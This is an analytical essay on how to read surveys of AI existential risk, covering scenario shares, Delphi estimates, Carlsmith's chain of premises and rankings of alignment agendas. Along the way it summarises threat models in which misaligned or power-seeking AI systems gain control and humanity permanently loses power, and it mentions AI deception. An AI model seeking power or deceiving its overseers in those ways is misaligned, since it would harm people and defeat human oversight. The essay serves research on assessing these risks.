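All five named scenarios could have similar medians because respondents considered them about equally likely, or because each scenario had its own supporters. The means cannot distinguish between these explanations. In the earlier example of three people who each give a different scenario 80%, every mean is 33%, the same as if all three had divided the 100% evenly. The medians are more informative, because they add up to only 30% in that example but would add up to 100% if everyone gave the same answers. The six medians in the 2020 survey add up to between 70% and 82.5%, so respondents did not all give the same answers, but the total is much closer to 100% than in the example.

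Individual respondents disagreed about which scenario was most likely, and every scenario received a share of 70% or more from at least one of them. An even division among the six options would give each about 17%, but 96% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least one scenario, 89% to at least two and 64% to at least three. Giving three options no more than 10% each leaves at least 70% for the other three, so most respondents clearly had favourites.

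Respondents differed on which scenarios they considered most likely. Every named scenario had a median of at least 10%, which means that at least half of those who rated it gave it 10% or more. If nearly everyone had dismissed war, for instance, its median would have been close to zero.

The team also calculated the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance between individual answers and their mean. It ranged from 9 to 18 percentage points across the scenarios and was 13 points for superintelligence. If everyone agreed, it would be zero. For comparison, the team imagined respondents split evenly into six camps, each giving 100% to a different option. Each option would then have a mean of about 17%, with one-sixth of respondents 83 points above it and the rest 17 points below, so the mean absolute deviation would be about 28 points.

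The actual figures are between a third and two-thirds of the figure for six camps. This comparison suits the named scenarios, whose means were close to 17%, but it makes opinion about "other" look more polarised than it was, because the mean for "other" was 25%. If a quarter of respondents had given "other" 100% and the rest had given it nothing, the mean would have been the same and the average distance would have been 37.5 points.

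Most respondents therefore did not fully commit to one scenario, but their answers still differed a lot. The middle half of the answers for superintelligence ranged from 5% to 20%, a fourfold difference in how likely respondents thought it was to have been the cause. For at least one other option, the middle half spanned 31 percentage points.

Rob Bensinger asked in the discussion under *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* whether people who favoured one scenario also tended to favour another. Clarke replied that the correlations were weak, but that they might have been stronger if the team had not asked people to skip scenarios they had barely considered. The weak correlations count against two broad groups, one worried about misaligned AI and the other about what people will do with AI, because each group would have given high shares to several scenarios at once. They do not rule out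 camps devoted to a single scenario, because even with the six imaginary camps, the correlation between any two options would be only −0.2.

### Low confidence and changed minds

Respondents also rated their confidence in these estimates from 0 to 6, where 0 meant choosing answers at random and 6 meant being as certain as one is about the odds of a fair die. The median rating was 2.

Despite their uncertainty, most respondents divided the 100% unevenly. They may have clearly favored some scenarios while expecting that more thought could change their minds. If so, some of the disagreement between respondents may be temporary, since someone who says 20% one month might say 10% the next. Nobody asked the same people again, so the size of this effect is unknown.

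Of the respondents, 69% said they had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario since their first year in AI safety or governance. They may have come to doubt that one system could suddenly become far more capable than people, but the team warned that they might simply have come to think some other catastrophe would happen first. Almost all the alternatives had become prominent only in the previous four years or so, and any share of the risk that a respondent gave to a new scenario had to come from the old ones.

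A scenario's share of the risk can also fall while its probability stays the same. Suppose a researcher once put the overall chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and gave superintelligence an 80% share, so her probability for that scenario was 8%. If she then learns about other dangers, raises the overall chance to 20%, and lowers superintelligence's share to 40%, her probability for that scenario is still 8%.

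The team concluded that researchers should examine the scenarios in more detail, including the less familiar ones. Disagreement alone is weak support for this because, as the team acknowledged, people had already tried to settle some of these questions, and continued disagreement could mean that progress is difficult. But the team thought that few people had worked seriously on the problem and that much of the easier work remained.

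### From shares to probabilities

The overall median in this survey was 10%, and superintelligence had a median share of at least 10%. The chance that safety researchers gave to a catastrophe through superintelligence may be far from the product of these medians, about 1%, because the person with the median answer to one question is usually not the person with the median answer to the other.

| | Overall probability of catastrophe | Share of superintelligence | Probability of catastrophe through superintelligence |
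|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 2% | 40% | 0.8% |
| Second person | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Third person | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Median | 20% | 40% | 1% |

In this made-up example, the medians of the two answers multiply to 8%, but the median of the three people's actual probabilities is 1%. Means also give the wrong result, since the mean overall probability (about 27%) times the mean share (about 32%) is roughly 9%, whereas the mean of the last column is nearly 11%. The only reliable method is to multiply each person's two numbers before summarising the results.

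Adding shares together raises the same difficulty. The medians for the three misalignment scenarios add up to between 30% and 37.5%, but when the team added the shares within each person's answers, the median total was 50%. A reader who had only the separate medians would have thought respondents gave misalignment a much smaller share of the risk than they did.

Nobody outside the team can do the multiplication for the 2020 survey, because the three researchers promised respondents that nobody else would see the raw answers. They later found this frustrating when they wanted help with the analysis. Based on the published medians alone, the median probability for superintelligence could be almost anything up to 10%. It cannot be higher because a single scenario cannot be more probable than all AI catastrophes together.

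Astral Codex Ten made a related mistake in reporting that people in the field mostly gave about a 10% chance that unaligned AI would cause human extinction. The 10% also covered war, misuse and futures in which humans survive. Anyone who assigned any probability to those outcomes must have put extinction through unaligned AI below their overall figure.

### Overlapping scenarios and a large "other"

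The team tried to prevent double counting. A catastrophe counted under the scenario about easily measured goals only if neither of the other misalignment scenarios had also occurred, and misuse in a war that AI had made possible counted under war. Several respondents still pointed out that the scenarios overlapped. The same problem had come up in testing, when about ten people talked through their reactions as they filled in the questionnaire. Their suggestions alternated between making the scenarios mutually exclusive and letting them overlap.

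*What failure looks like* explains why the boundaries are hard to draw. Christiano wrote that no clean line separates a system whose measurable goal has completely stopped matching what people want from one that was never pursuing that goal. He also described how the slow loss of control can turn into the sudden one. If a war between two countries then sets off the final collapse, three of the survey's five scenarios have contributed to the same catastrophe. The survey's definition of war requires deliberate human action to be the immediate cause, so this case probably belongs under influence-seeking systems, but a respondent who thinks the war mattered most could easily put it under war.

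The superintelligence and influence-seeking scenarios also differ partly in speed. Christiano expected that if progress were fast enough, the same problems would arise inside one AI laboratory instead of across the world, and the result would look more like the traditional story of a single system taking over. The survey's description of superintelligence mentions one system, while Astral Codex Ten's summary has "one (or a few)". A respondent who expected three systems to take over within a month could have chosen either category.

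The wording of the scenario about easily measured goals may have lowered its share. It describes humanity permanently losing "some influence over the future", whereas the scenario about influence-seeking systems ends with people dead or without any influence. Losing some influence need not be an existential catastrophe, so respondents who pictured a mild loss would have had little reason to give this scenario a large share, even if they thought that loss very likely.

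The team named one scenario "Superintelligence" after Bostrom's book. The book contains many scenarios, and the team used its title for the one they thought most readers remembered. They later considered this a mistake. Respondents who went by the label could have included several other scenarios from the book, and those who disagreed with the book in general could have given the scenario a lower probability for that reason.

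The largest category, "other", had a median share of 20%, but it is the least informative about what respondents expected. It combines an unknown number of scenarios, so it can't usefully be ranked as a single cause, and a longer list would probably have made it smaller. Some respondents described in comments what they had included in "other". Most of these scenarios had never appeared in public, and the rest had received less study than the five on the list. At least a few were variations on the misalignment scenarios, so the 50% for misalignment is probably somewhat too low.

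Small differences between the named scenarios have little significance. The mean share was 18% for easily measured goals and 16% for each of the other two misalignment scenarios. If war and misuse were both at the lowest published value, 15%, the six means would add up to 105%, which is more than rounding can explain. If every respondent had given a share for all six scenarios and those shares totaled 100%, the means would also total 100%. Respondents probably left different scenarios blank because of the one-hour rule, in which case each mean comes from a slightly different group.

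The team had not registered hypotheses or an analysis method in advance, which makes it easier to find patterns that are due to chance. One team member later wrote that they should have asked more open questions, because terms such as "existential catastrophe" were too vague for precise probabilities. Several readers had found the answers to the two open questions the most interesting part of the survey.

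### Why the shares do not rank research fields

In 2023 a reader of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* matched each scenario with a field of research that might prevent it, and calculated from the shares that work on cooperation would be only half as important as work on the hardest alignment problems. Clarke doubted that the survey could support this, because respondents had been very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and one field could help prevent several scenarios. Better cooperation, for example, could make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely.

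The reader replied that uncertain estimates are still worth using when nothing better is available, and that the misalignment scenarios did not seem to overlap much with the two involving deliberate human harm. The first point is reasonable, but Clarke's objection about matching fields to scenarios remains. If war accounts for 15% of AI catastrophes and misalignment for 50%, better cooperation that prevented one-tenth of each would prevent 6.5% of all AI catastrophes. A technical method that prevented one-tenth of misalignment catastrophes and had no effect on war would prevent 5%, but the reader's method would rank it well ahead of cooperation.

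## Other ways of dividing the risk

The 2020 survey divided AI catastrophes into mutually exclusive causes, so each person's shares had to add up to 100%. Other researchers have rated overlapping hazards, or have broken a single route to catastrophe into a chain of steps. The percentages from these three methods mean different things and combine in different ways.

| Structure | Example, for fires in a warehouse | How the numbers combine |
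|---|---|---|
| Exclusive causes | Faulty wiring starts 60% of fires and something else starts 40% | They add up to 100% |
| Overlapping hazards | This year there is a 3% chance of a fire involving faulty wiring and a 2% chance of one involving a blocked exit | The chance of at least one is between 3% and 5% |
| Chain of steps | There is a 10% chance of a fire, a 20% chance that the sprinklers then fail and a 50% chance that the building then burns down | They multiply to 1% |

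### Twenty-four overlapping risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked about overlapping hazards. The team, led from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, recruited 272 experts in 37 countries for a Delphi study, in which people answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025.

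The 24 risks came from an earlier project that sorted 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks. They include discrimination, fraud and environmental harm as well as AI pursuing its own goals. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points of probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a similar scale, such as the global collapse of democracy.

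The experts did this for two futures. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments take no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make sensible, cost-effective efforts.

| Risk | Average probability of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
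| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks averaged 10% or more. With mitigations, five stayed above 10%, and all 24 were still at 5% or more.

The team's published list of the five most severe risks does not include AI pursuing its own goals. The list ranks risks by their average severity across all five levels of harm, and false information ranked fifth even though its probability of catastrophe was only 12.8%. A safety researcher who cares mainly about the worst outcomes would rank AI pursuing its own goals above false information.

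This panel is much broader than those of the five main surveys, which polled safety researchers. Experts qualified with two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk, and some nominated themselves. Fewer than half (125) claimed expertise in AI pursuing its own goals. The team warns that volunteers may be more worried than other experts, and may be especially worried about their own subject. Only 34 people claimed expertise in environmental harm, for instance, and it was one of the five risks that stayed above 10%.

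### Why the 18 risks do not add up to 85%

Suppose that 18 independent risks each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The chance that none of them does is 0.9^18, or 15%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 85%.

The Delphi figures do not support that conclusion. If the same events would count as catastrophes under all 18 headings, the chance of at least one would be only 10%. Saeri and colleagues note that they did not ask for the joint probability and that the outcomes are probably correlated. But anyone who accepts all the published averages must put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 21.5% or more, because that is the average for dangerous capabilities alone.

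The headings overlap. If AI helps someone make a biological weapon, the attack belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, as the team acknowledges. It might also belong under competitive dynamics if a company had released the system early to beat a rival, and under governance failure if regulators had let it. Competitive dynamics and governance failure make other harms more likely but would rarely cause a catastrophe by themselves.

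The financial threshold also makes the figures hard to interpret. The team raised it from $10 billion to $100 billion after pilot tests because some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage each year. Even at the higher figure, the scale treats a million deaths as equivalent to a $100 billion loss, or $100,000 per death. Two experts could both answer 15%, one because of fraud that kills nobody and the other because of a pandemic. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's website, argues that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under most risk-governance frameworks. This is easier to accept for a million deaths than for a large financial loss.

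### Dividing the risk by the size of the harm

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) shows how much forecasts depend on the threshold for harm. The institute asked its panel about harms of very different sizes between 19 May and 10 June 2026.

| Outcome | Median expert forecast |
|---|---|
| An AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, by the end of 2050 | 62% |
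| AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years, by 2050, if AI progress is slow | 1% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 5% |

Any catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity also kills at least 50 people, so adding the percentages would count the larger catastrophe twice.

The panel's superforecasters put the probability of the smaller event at 70%, even higher than the experts did, and the public put it at 35%. Panellists most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Infrastructure errors do not fit any of the five named scenarios in the 2020 survey, so the most likely causes of a serious accident may differ from those of an existential catastrophe.

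The institute's figures also give some reason to doubt that the Delphi risks add up to a very high total. Experts and superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance that the smaller event, with its threshold of 50 deaths, would happen by 2031. That figure appears to assume that such an event happens by 2050, in which case the overall chance by 2031 is nearer 16%. The Delphi panel gave 21.5% to dangerous capabilities alone, even though its threshold was a million deaths.

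The difference may come partly from what each survey counted. The Delphi scale included harms such as the loss of democracy, and respondents may have added up losses over five years, whereas the institute asked about a single event. The institute's experts expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $25 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028 even with slow AI progress. At that rate, total losses would pass $100 billion by the end of 2029, although AI would not be responsible for all of them. The Delphi figures are also means, while the institute's are medians.

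Assuming rapid AI progress, the panel's median expert put the chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 10% from AI and 15% from any cause. The institute calculated AI's share of this risk separately for each expert, which avoids the mistake of dividing one median by the other. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress.

### Carlsmith's chain of premises

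Joseph Carlsmith, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, used a chain in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report that he first drafted in 2021. He split one route to catastrophe before 2070 into six premises:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) gives research, military strategy and persuasion as examples.
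2. People have strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways their makers did not intend, with serious effects.
5. This grows until humanity permanently loses power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Each premise's probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true. Multiplying Carlsmith's six numbers gives about 5%, the same as six premises at 61% each. According to *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that do not fit the premises. A commenter there objected that 5% implies 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed far too high. A year later Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%, according to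 *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of his report.

Open Philanthropy also asked outside reviewers to assign their own probabilities to the premises. In the discussion under *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, one reviewer gives 0.4% as the product of his answers, and a commenter mocks another reviewer's result of 0.00002%, which is 250,000 times smaller than Carlsmith's.

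Multiplication turns moderate disagreements about each step into much larger ones about the total. Someone who halved the probability of all six steps, from 61% to about 30%, would get a product 64 times smaller, or 0.08%. People's estimates for each step are more informative than the product because they show where people disagree.

### Multiplying whole distributions

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, by Alex Bates (2022), collected estimates for a similar chain from 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. The survey assumed that AGI would exist because Bates was entering a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that had put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if AGI is built. The survey also added a step to exclude disasters that people cause on purpose.

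| Step, supposing the earlier ones are true | All 42 respondents | The 14 experts |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gains the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| The damage grows until humanity permanently loses power | 57.0% | 75.9% |
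| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the averages | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Direct answer to a question about the whole risk | 23.2% | 39.1% |

Bates thought that multiplying averages hid the importance of disagreement among respondents, which was large for some steps. One very low estimate is enough to make the whole product small. For example, four steps of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a step of 100% can't raise that total.

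To capture this, Bates borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to estimate how likely it is that humanity is alone in the universe. A computer picks one respondent's answer at random for the first step, another's for the second, and so on, then multiplies the answers. It repeats this 5,000 times.

Suppose a chain has two steps, and for each step half of the respondents answer 90% and half answer 10%. The average for each step is 50%, so multiplying the averages gives 25%. Picking one answer at random for each step and multiplying the two gives four equally likely results: 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%. Their mean is still 25%, but three of the four are 9% or less. Their geometric mean, the fourth root of their product, is 9%.

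In Bates's simulation, about half of the products were below 3%, around 5% were 50% or more, and the geometric mean was 1.6%. Bates offered that mean as the best estimate of the risk and concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

The spread is a useful finding, but the answers do not imply that the probability of catastrophe is 1.6%. If four coins had the chances of landing heads from the two-step example (81%, 9%, 9% and 1%), someone who picked one at random and tossed it would have a 25% chance of heads, even though three of the coins have low chances. Likewise, someone who thinks the simulated products are all equally likely to be right should use their ordinary mean, which stays close to 18.7%.

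A commenter in the forum discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk* defended a related kind of geometric average as a sensible default for combining the forecasts of equally well-informed people, though they accepted that there are exceptions. But each of the 5,000 products mixed answers from different people, so none was any one person's forecast. When Bates asked the 42 respondents directly about the whole risk, their answers averaged 23.2%.

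Random mixing also ignores links between the steps, a weakness that Bates acknowledged. In the two-step example, suppose the people who answer 90% to the first step also answer 90% to the second. The only possible products are then 81% and 1%, and their mean is 41% instead of 25%.

### Whether long chains understate the risk

Some critics think that any long chain of steps pushes estimates down, which they call the multi-stage fallacy. When people estimate the fifth step, for example, they may not fully imagine a world in which the first four have happened, where the fifth would be much more likely. They may also hesitate to give any step a probability close to 100%. One commenter on the reviews pointed out that anybody can invent extra conditions, such as the universe not having ended. If a forecaster is too modest to put any of ten such conditions above 99%, they reduce the total by about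 a tenth for no good reason.

The reviewer whose answers multiplied to 0.4% was surprised, because he would have predicted a couple of percent. He thought the number of steps might have biased his answer downwards. In Bates's survey, the product was also lower than the direct estimate, by about a fifth among all respondents and a quarter among the experts, though Bates regarded the two as roughly consistent. Some of the gap may come from multiplying averages instead of each person's own answers, which gives a lower result when the same people give high answers at every step.

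A gap of this kind doesn't show which number is wrong. Bates argued that people's intuition is at fault, because they expect a middling result from a chain of many high probabilities and one low one. If so, the direct answer is too high.

The estimate also depends on whether the chain lists the steps to catastrophe or the steps to survival. Carlsmith listed things that must all happen for a catastrophe to occur. If six things must instead go right for humanity to survive, and each has a 61% chance, the probability of catastrophe is 95%. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) examines a model of AI risk built from layers of protection and argues that dependence between the layers makes catastrophe more likely than it first appears.

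Bates's model also assumes that only one AGI is ever built. If ten systems each had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk would be about 40%.

### Dividing the risk by remedy

Bensinger's survey divided catastrophes differently, asking one question about those resulting from a lack of technical safety research and another about those resulting from AI systems not doing what their deployers intended. According to *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, he had planned to ask only the first question and added the second at a colleague's suggestion.

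One respondent answered 20% to the first question and 90% to the second, explaining that enough technical research was necessary but far from sufficient. Another answered 20% and 50% because work on how people deploy AI seemed very important but did not count as technical research. If everything both respondents counted under the first question also counted under the second, subtracting the first answer from the second gives the risk each thought would remain even after a vast technical programme, which is 70% for one and 30% for the other.

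Remedies overlap even more than hazards do. If better technical research could have prevented six of ten possible catastrophes and better regulation seven, then either one alone would have been enough to prevent at least three. The shares of risk that different remedies could prevent can therefore add up to well over 100%. Bensinger's first question was also about a hypothetical, enormous research effort, so even a high answer doesn't show how much a few more researchers would achieve now.

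### Choosing research

An exclusive share limits how much risk a line of research can remove. If the total risk is 10% and war's share of it is 15%, preventing every such war would remove at most 1.5 percentage points. It would remove less if another catastrophe would have followed anyway.

When risks overlap, removing one could lower the total by anything from nothing to its full probability, depending on how many of the same events also fall under other headings. Comparing the two Delphi futures is more useful. The experts expected mitigations to cut the risk from competitive dynamics by more than half and the risk from AI pursuing its own goals by nearly half, so they did not consider either hopeless. However, Saeri and colleagues caution that the largest reductions may only reflect how high those risks started, or mitigations already under way. They also did not ask which mitigations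 would work, and the experts probably imagined different ones.

In a chain, halving the probability of any step halves the total, however likely that step was. A researcher choosing where to work therefore needs to know which step people could reduce by the largest fraction, and a step's high probability does not show this. Cutting the 57% step in Bates's survey by ten percentage points would lower the total from 18.7% to 15.4%, while the same cut to the 97.2% step would lower it only to 16.8%. Carlsmith explicitly set aside the question of which interventions are available.

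Researchers can also use chains to identify which disagreements are worth investigating. The largest single source of disagreement between the experts and the full group was whether people could contain a misaligned AI. Bates attributed almost all of the difference between the two groups' totals to this step, which overstates its effect somewhat. Putting the experts' 75.9% for the step into the full group's chain raises the total from 18.7% to about 25%, a little over halfway to the experts' 29.6%. Bates recommended that funders spend much more on finding out whether the risk is high or low before settling on one strategy for reducing it.

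## Which research agendas alignment researchers call promising

In early 2024, AE Studio asked about 125 alignment researchers how promising they found the main agendas in their field. They rated evaluations and interpretability highest and theory lowest. Most also doubted that the field as a whole was on track.

### What "promising" can mean

People can call different agendas promising even when they agree on each one's chance of success. Suppose 300 people work on one agenda, which has a 30% chance of greatly reducing the risk from AI, and three people work on another, which has a 5% chance. Ten more researchers might raise the first agenda's chance to only 30.5% but the second's to 8%. A funder deciding where to give additional money should then prefer the second, largely because so few people have tried it. A student might still join the first because it has more jobs and mentors.

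After AE Studio published its results, a researcher who works on another survey, of the effective altruism community, commented that people tend to call something "promising" when it is new and undeveloped. They may not use the word for a large, established field, even if they would give that field more money. The comment was about charitable causes, but it also applies to research agendas. The AE Studio team replied that it would give the other survey's results more weight in specific decisions, partly because that survey had asked more precise questions about resources.

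Other wordings set a different standard. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*, from CaML, a group that studies how to make AI systems compassionate, asked whether research into the suffering of digital minds is tractable enough to work on. Respondents could agree and still rank it below many other fields. In their July 2026 polls, Brazilek and colleagues used the next-dollar question to compare two fields, even though respondents might consider one a prerequisite for the other. A necessary field can lose that comparison if it already has enough money.

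### The 2024 ranking

AE Studio's respondents rated groups of research directions on a five-point scale from "very unpromising" to "very promising". Berg and colleagues took the groups from *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*.

| Place | Group | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Understanding and testing models | Evaluations, interpretability |
| 2 | Methods applied to current kinds of models | Removing deception, further training, editing a model's internals, making its goals robust |
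| 3 | Having AI do the alignment work | Superalignment, OpenAI's plan to use AI systems to help align more capable ones |
| 4 | Theory | Provably safe designs, corrigibility |

The order alone doesn't show whether respondents thought theory was unpromising or just less promising than everything else. The team published charts of the distributions and put the anonymised answers and the code for its analysis tool in a public repository, *alignment survey dashboard*. Readers can use the tool to filter the answers, for example by respondents' experience.

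The ranking also covers only the directions on the list. Respondents who thought the best idea was missing could say so in an open question about what the field neglected. Some named brain-like AGI, meaning AGI built on principles similar to the human brain's, and several wanted more work with cognitive psychologists and behavioural scientists. Berg and colleagues stressed that the ratings came from one set of researchers working within one set of categories, and they did not think all theorists should switch to interpretability.

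### What respondents thought their colleagues believed

AE Studio asked respondents for their own view on each question, and later asked them to predict the view of the alignment community as a whole. Respondents accurately predicted how the community would rank the agendas, which Berg and colleagues took as a sign that researchers know their field well.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a group's predictions can match its ratings overall even if its members know nothing about one another's views. If three researchers rate theory at −2, 0 and +2, and each assumes that everyone else agrees with them, their predictions will also be −2, 0 and +2. As a group, the predictions match the ratings exactly, but two of the three researchers are wrong about the average. A better test would compare each person's prediction with the group's actual average.

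The errors are more informative, because people who simply assumed that others agreed with them would not have made them.

| Statement | Respondents' own view | Their prediction of the community's view |
|---|---|---|
| AGI will exist within five years | Most did not expect it | Most would expect it |
| Advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive | Mostly disagreed | Would mostly agree |
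| Alignment should involve more disciplines | More than 55% agreed | Would be lukewarm |
| The field will make significant progress on alignment before AGI | Not pessimistic | Would be more pessimistic |

Berg and colleagues connected these errors with the false-consensus effect, in which people overestimate how many others share their opinion. The errors look more like the opposite, pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately reject a view but think the others hold it. Researchers may predict the ranking better because they can see what their colleagues publish and where they work, whereas they may learn about colleagues' expectations mainly from a few prominent writers with unusual views. In the open answers, some respondents complained that a few thought leaders had too much influence on the field.

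The second row of the table concerns an old worry in the field, that safety research might also make AI more capable and so bring the danger closer. Respondents also mostly rejected the statement that nobody should do alignment research with "some probability" of advancing capabilities. Almost any useful research has some such probability, so even a person who would avoid research with a 50% chance of speeding up AI could disagree with the statement.

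Berg and colleagues suggested that researchers see capabilities advancing so fast that alignment work would add little to the speed. Experts interviewed in the same period gave other reasons. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) spoke to 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, and many objected when he asked whether the research they favoured could speed up AI. They replied that all useful safety research might do so and that avoiding it altogether made no sense. Ajeya Cotra thought work that greatly improves people's ability to understand and control AI is worth doing even if it accelerates progress.

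### Promising agendas in a field that is not on track

Most of AE Studio's respondents did not think alignment research was on track to solve alignment before AGI, and most did not think current research covered the plausible approaches well. These opinions are consistent with the ranking, which only compared agendas with one another.

For example, a researcher might give the four groups in the ranking a 15%, 10%, 6% and 3% chance of solving alignment in time. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 30%. She would consider evaluations and interpretability the most promising group and still expect the field to fail. If she also thought that approaches nobody is working on had a reasonable chance of success, she would say that coverage is poor.

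Evaluations can also be promising without solving alignment, because a test that stops a company from releasing a dangerous system prevents harm even if nobody knows how to make that system safe. Eight of McLean's 17 interviewees thought technical solutions would help prevent a catastrophe, and five of those eight emphasised thorough safety tests for the most advanced models. Developers could run such tests voluntarily, or governments could require them before release.

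AE Studio's respondents were not pessimistic about making significant progress on alignment before AGI, but many of them probably expected that progress to fall short of a solution. More than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, which would give researchers more time. A reader who filtered the data found support of around 55% among respondents who had published a paper on alignment and 75% among those who hadn't. The question combined the two policies, so it doesn't show how many people wanted a complete pause.

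AE Studio now introduces its alignment work with the claim that less than a tenth of alignment researchers expect current methods to solve alignment by the time AGI arrives. In another version of the text, AE Studio links the figure to the 2024 survey and calls the respondents "top alignment researchers", though the survey was open to anyone associated with alignment. It had about 125 respondents, so less than a tenth is a dozen people at most. The rest did not necessarily expect failure, since the scale had a neutral option. The answers are now more than two years old.

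Berg and colleagues concluded from the doubts about progress and coverage that researchers should pursue more neglected approaches, which was already AE Studio's position. The company's *The Neglected Approaches Approach* says that the space of plausible research directions is vast and that researchers have satisfactorily explored only a small part of it. The survey's finding on coverage supports that description, but it doesn't show that the unexplored directions are any good. A respondent could think coverage is poor because many approaches are missing, yet give each only a tiny chance of success. Another might prefer to put more people on interpretability before starting anything new.

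### The Big Picture AI Safety interviews

McLean asked his interviewees which research direction or other activity would reduce existential risk the most, how it would do so, and whether it could backfire. This is narrower than asking what is promising, because it asks them to choose one option over the others.

Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, was the most popular answer, with six votes. Black-box evaluations, which test a model's behaviour from the outside, got four. Governance research and the technical work that supports it, such as finding ways for an international watchdog to detect the training of a large model, together also got four. AE Studio's list was purely technical, so governance could not have appeared in its ranking.

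Interviewees, like survey respondents, put interpretability and evaluations near the top, but supporters of the two disagreed. Evan Hubinger considered interpretability essential. He argued that developers can adjust how they train a model but do not know whether a given change makes deception more or less likely. He thought they had to look inside the model to establish in a reasonably robust way whether it was deceptive. Neel Nanda was more cautious and put mechanistic interpretability in the "big if true" category.

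Cotra thought evaluations could provide up to 85% of what the field needs, and that interpretability might provide all of it, but only after breakthroughs that there might not be time for. She and Ryan Greenblatt wanted a higher ratio of evaluations work to interpretability work. Two interviewees went further and were counted as votes against interpretability. AE Studio's summary combines evaluations and interpretability, which hides this disagreement.

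McLean also counted a view only when an interviewee raised it, and the conversations did not all cover the same topics, so six votes out of 17 doesn't mean the other 11 people disagreed. He chose people partly for their seniority, the diversity of their opinions and whether he could reach them. He approached several people at MIRI, which was known for theoretical research, but none were available. No respondent to the AE Studio survey named MIRI as their employer either, so both samples may have lacked some of the strongest supporters of theoretical research.

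### Why theory came last

Berg and colleagues suspected that researchers prefer evaluations and interpretability because these fields offer more direct, measurable and prestigious progress in the short term. They called the two fields "something of a local optimum", which is an option better than similar ones but not the best overall. If they are right, researchers keep choosing the best of the familiar options and miss a better one that would seem worse at first.

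This is a guess about respondents' motives, and AE Studio has a stake in it. The company's own approaches would fall under theory, and the guess turns theory's low rating into a reason to support theory. The guess may be correct, but other explanations fit the ranking at least as well.

Hubinger's explanation is that experiments have become much more useful. When MIRI did much of its theoretical work, there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on, so theory was the best option. By the time of his interview, he thought the best work was all empirical, though he believed this had been far less true three or four years earlier. On this account, researchers ranked theory last as a sensible response to changed circumstances.

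Adrià Garriga-Alonso gave a less charitable explanation, saying that past projects that relied only on theory had not worked very well and current ones would not either. Nine of the 17 interviewees thought the field had relied too much on certain theoretical arguments for AI risk, and four extended the criticism to research. They mostly meant past research and were more positive about how much empirical work the field was now doing. Some respondents may also have favoured their own field.

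AE Studio's explanation fits evaluations better than interpretability. Cotra valued evaluations because people were already making progress with them, but she saw little progress in mechanistic interpretability. Several people McLean spoke to considered it a speculative bet with a large possible reward. Researchers who mainly wanted quick, measurable results would have less reason to choose interpretability, unless its prestige made up for the uncertainty.

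One of the survey's own results also fits poorly with the explanation that a wish for early results drove the ranking. Respondents who said they more strongly preferred a smaller sum of money now over a larger one later rated theory slightly higher (r = 0.19), though under that explanation they should have rated it lower. Berg and colleagues suggested that people who care less about the future may feel less urgency about alignment, and so have more patience with impractical work. But the correlation accounts for under 4% of the variation in ratings of theory. The team also tested many relationships without fixing its hypotheses beforehand, so this one could easily be due to chance.

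### Opinion since 2024

AI has changed rapidly in the more than two years since the survey and the interviews. *No, alignment isn’t solved*, a news article in Transformer, reports that parts of alignment are proving easier than people had feared, but that the hardest problem remains untouched because current models are not really superhuman. Similarly, respondents to the AE Studio survey were fairly hopeful about progress but did not expect a solution in time.

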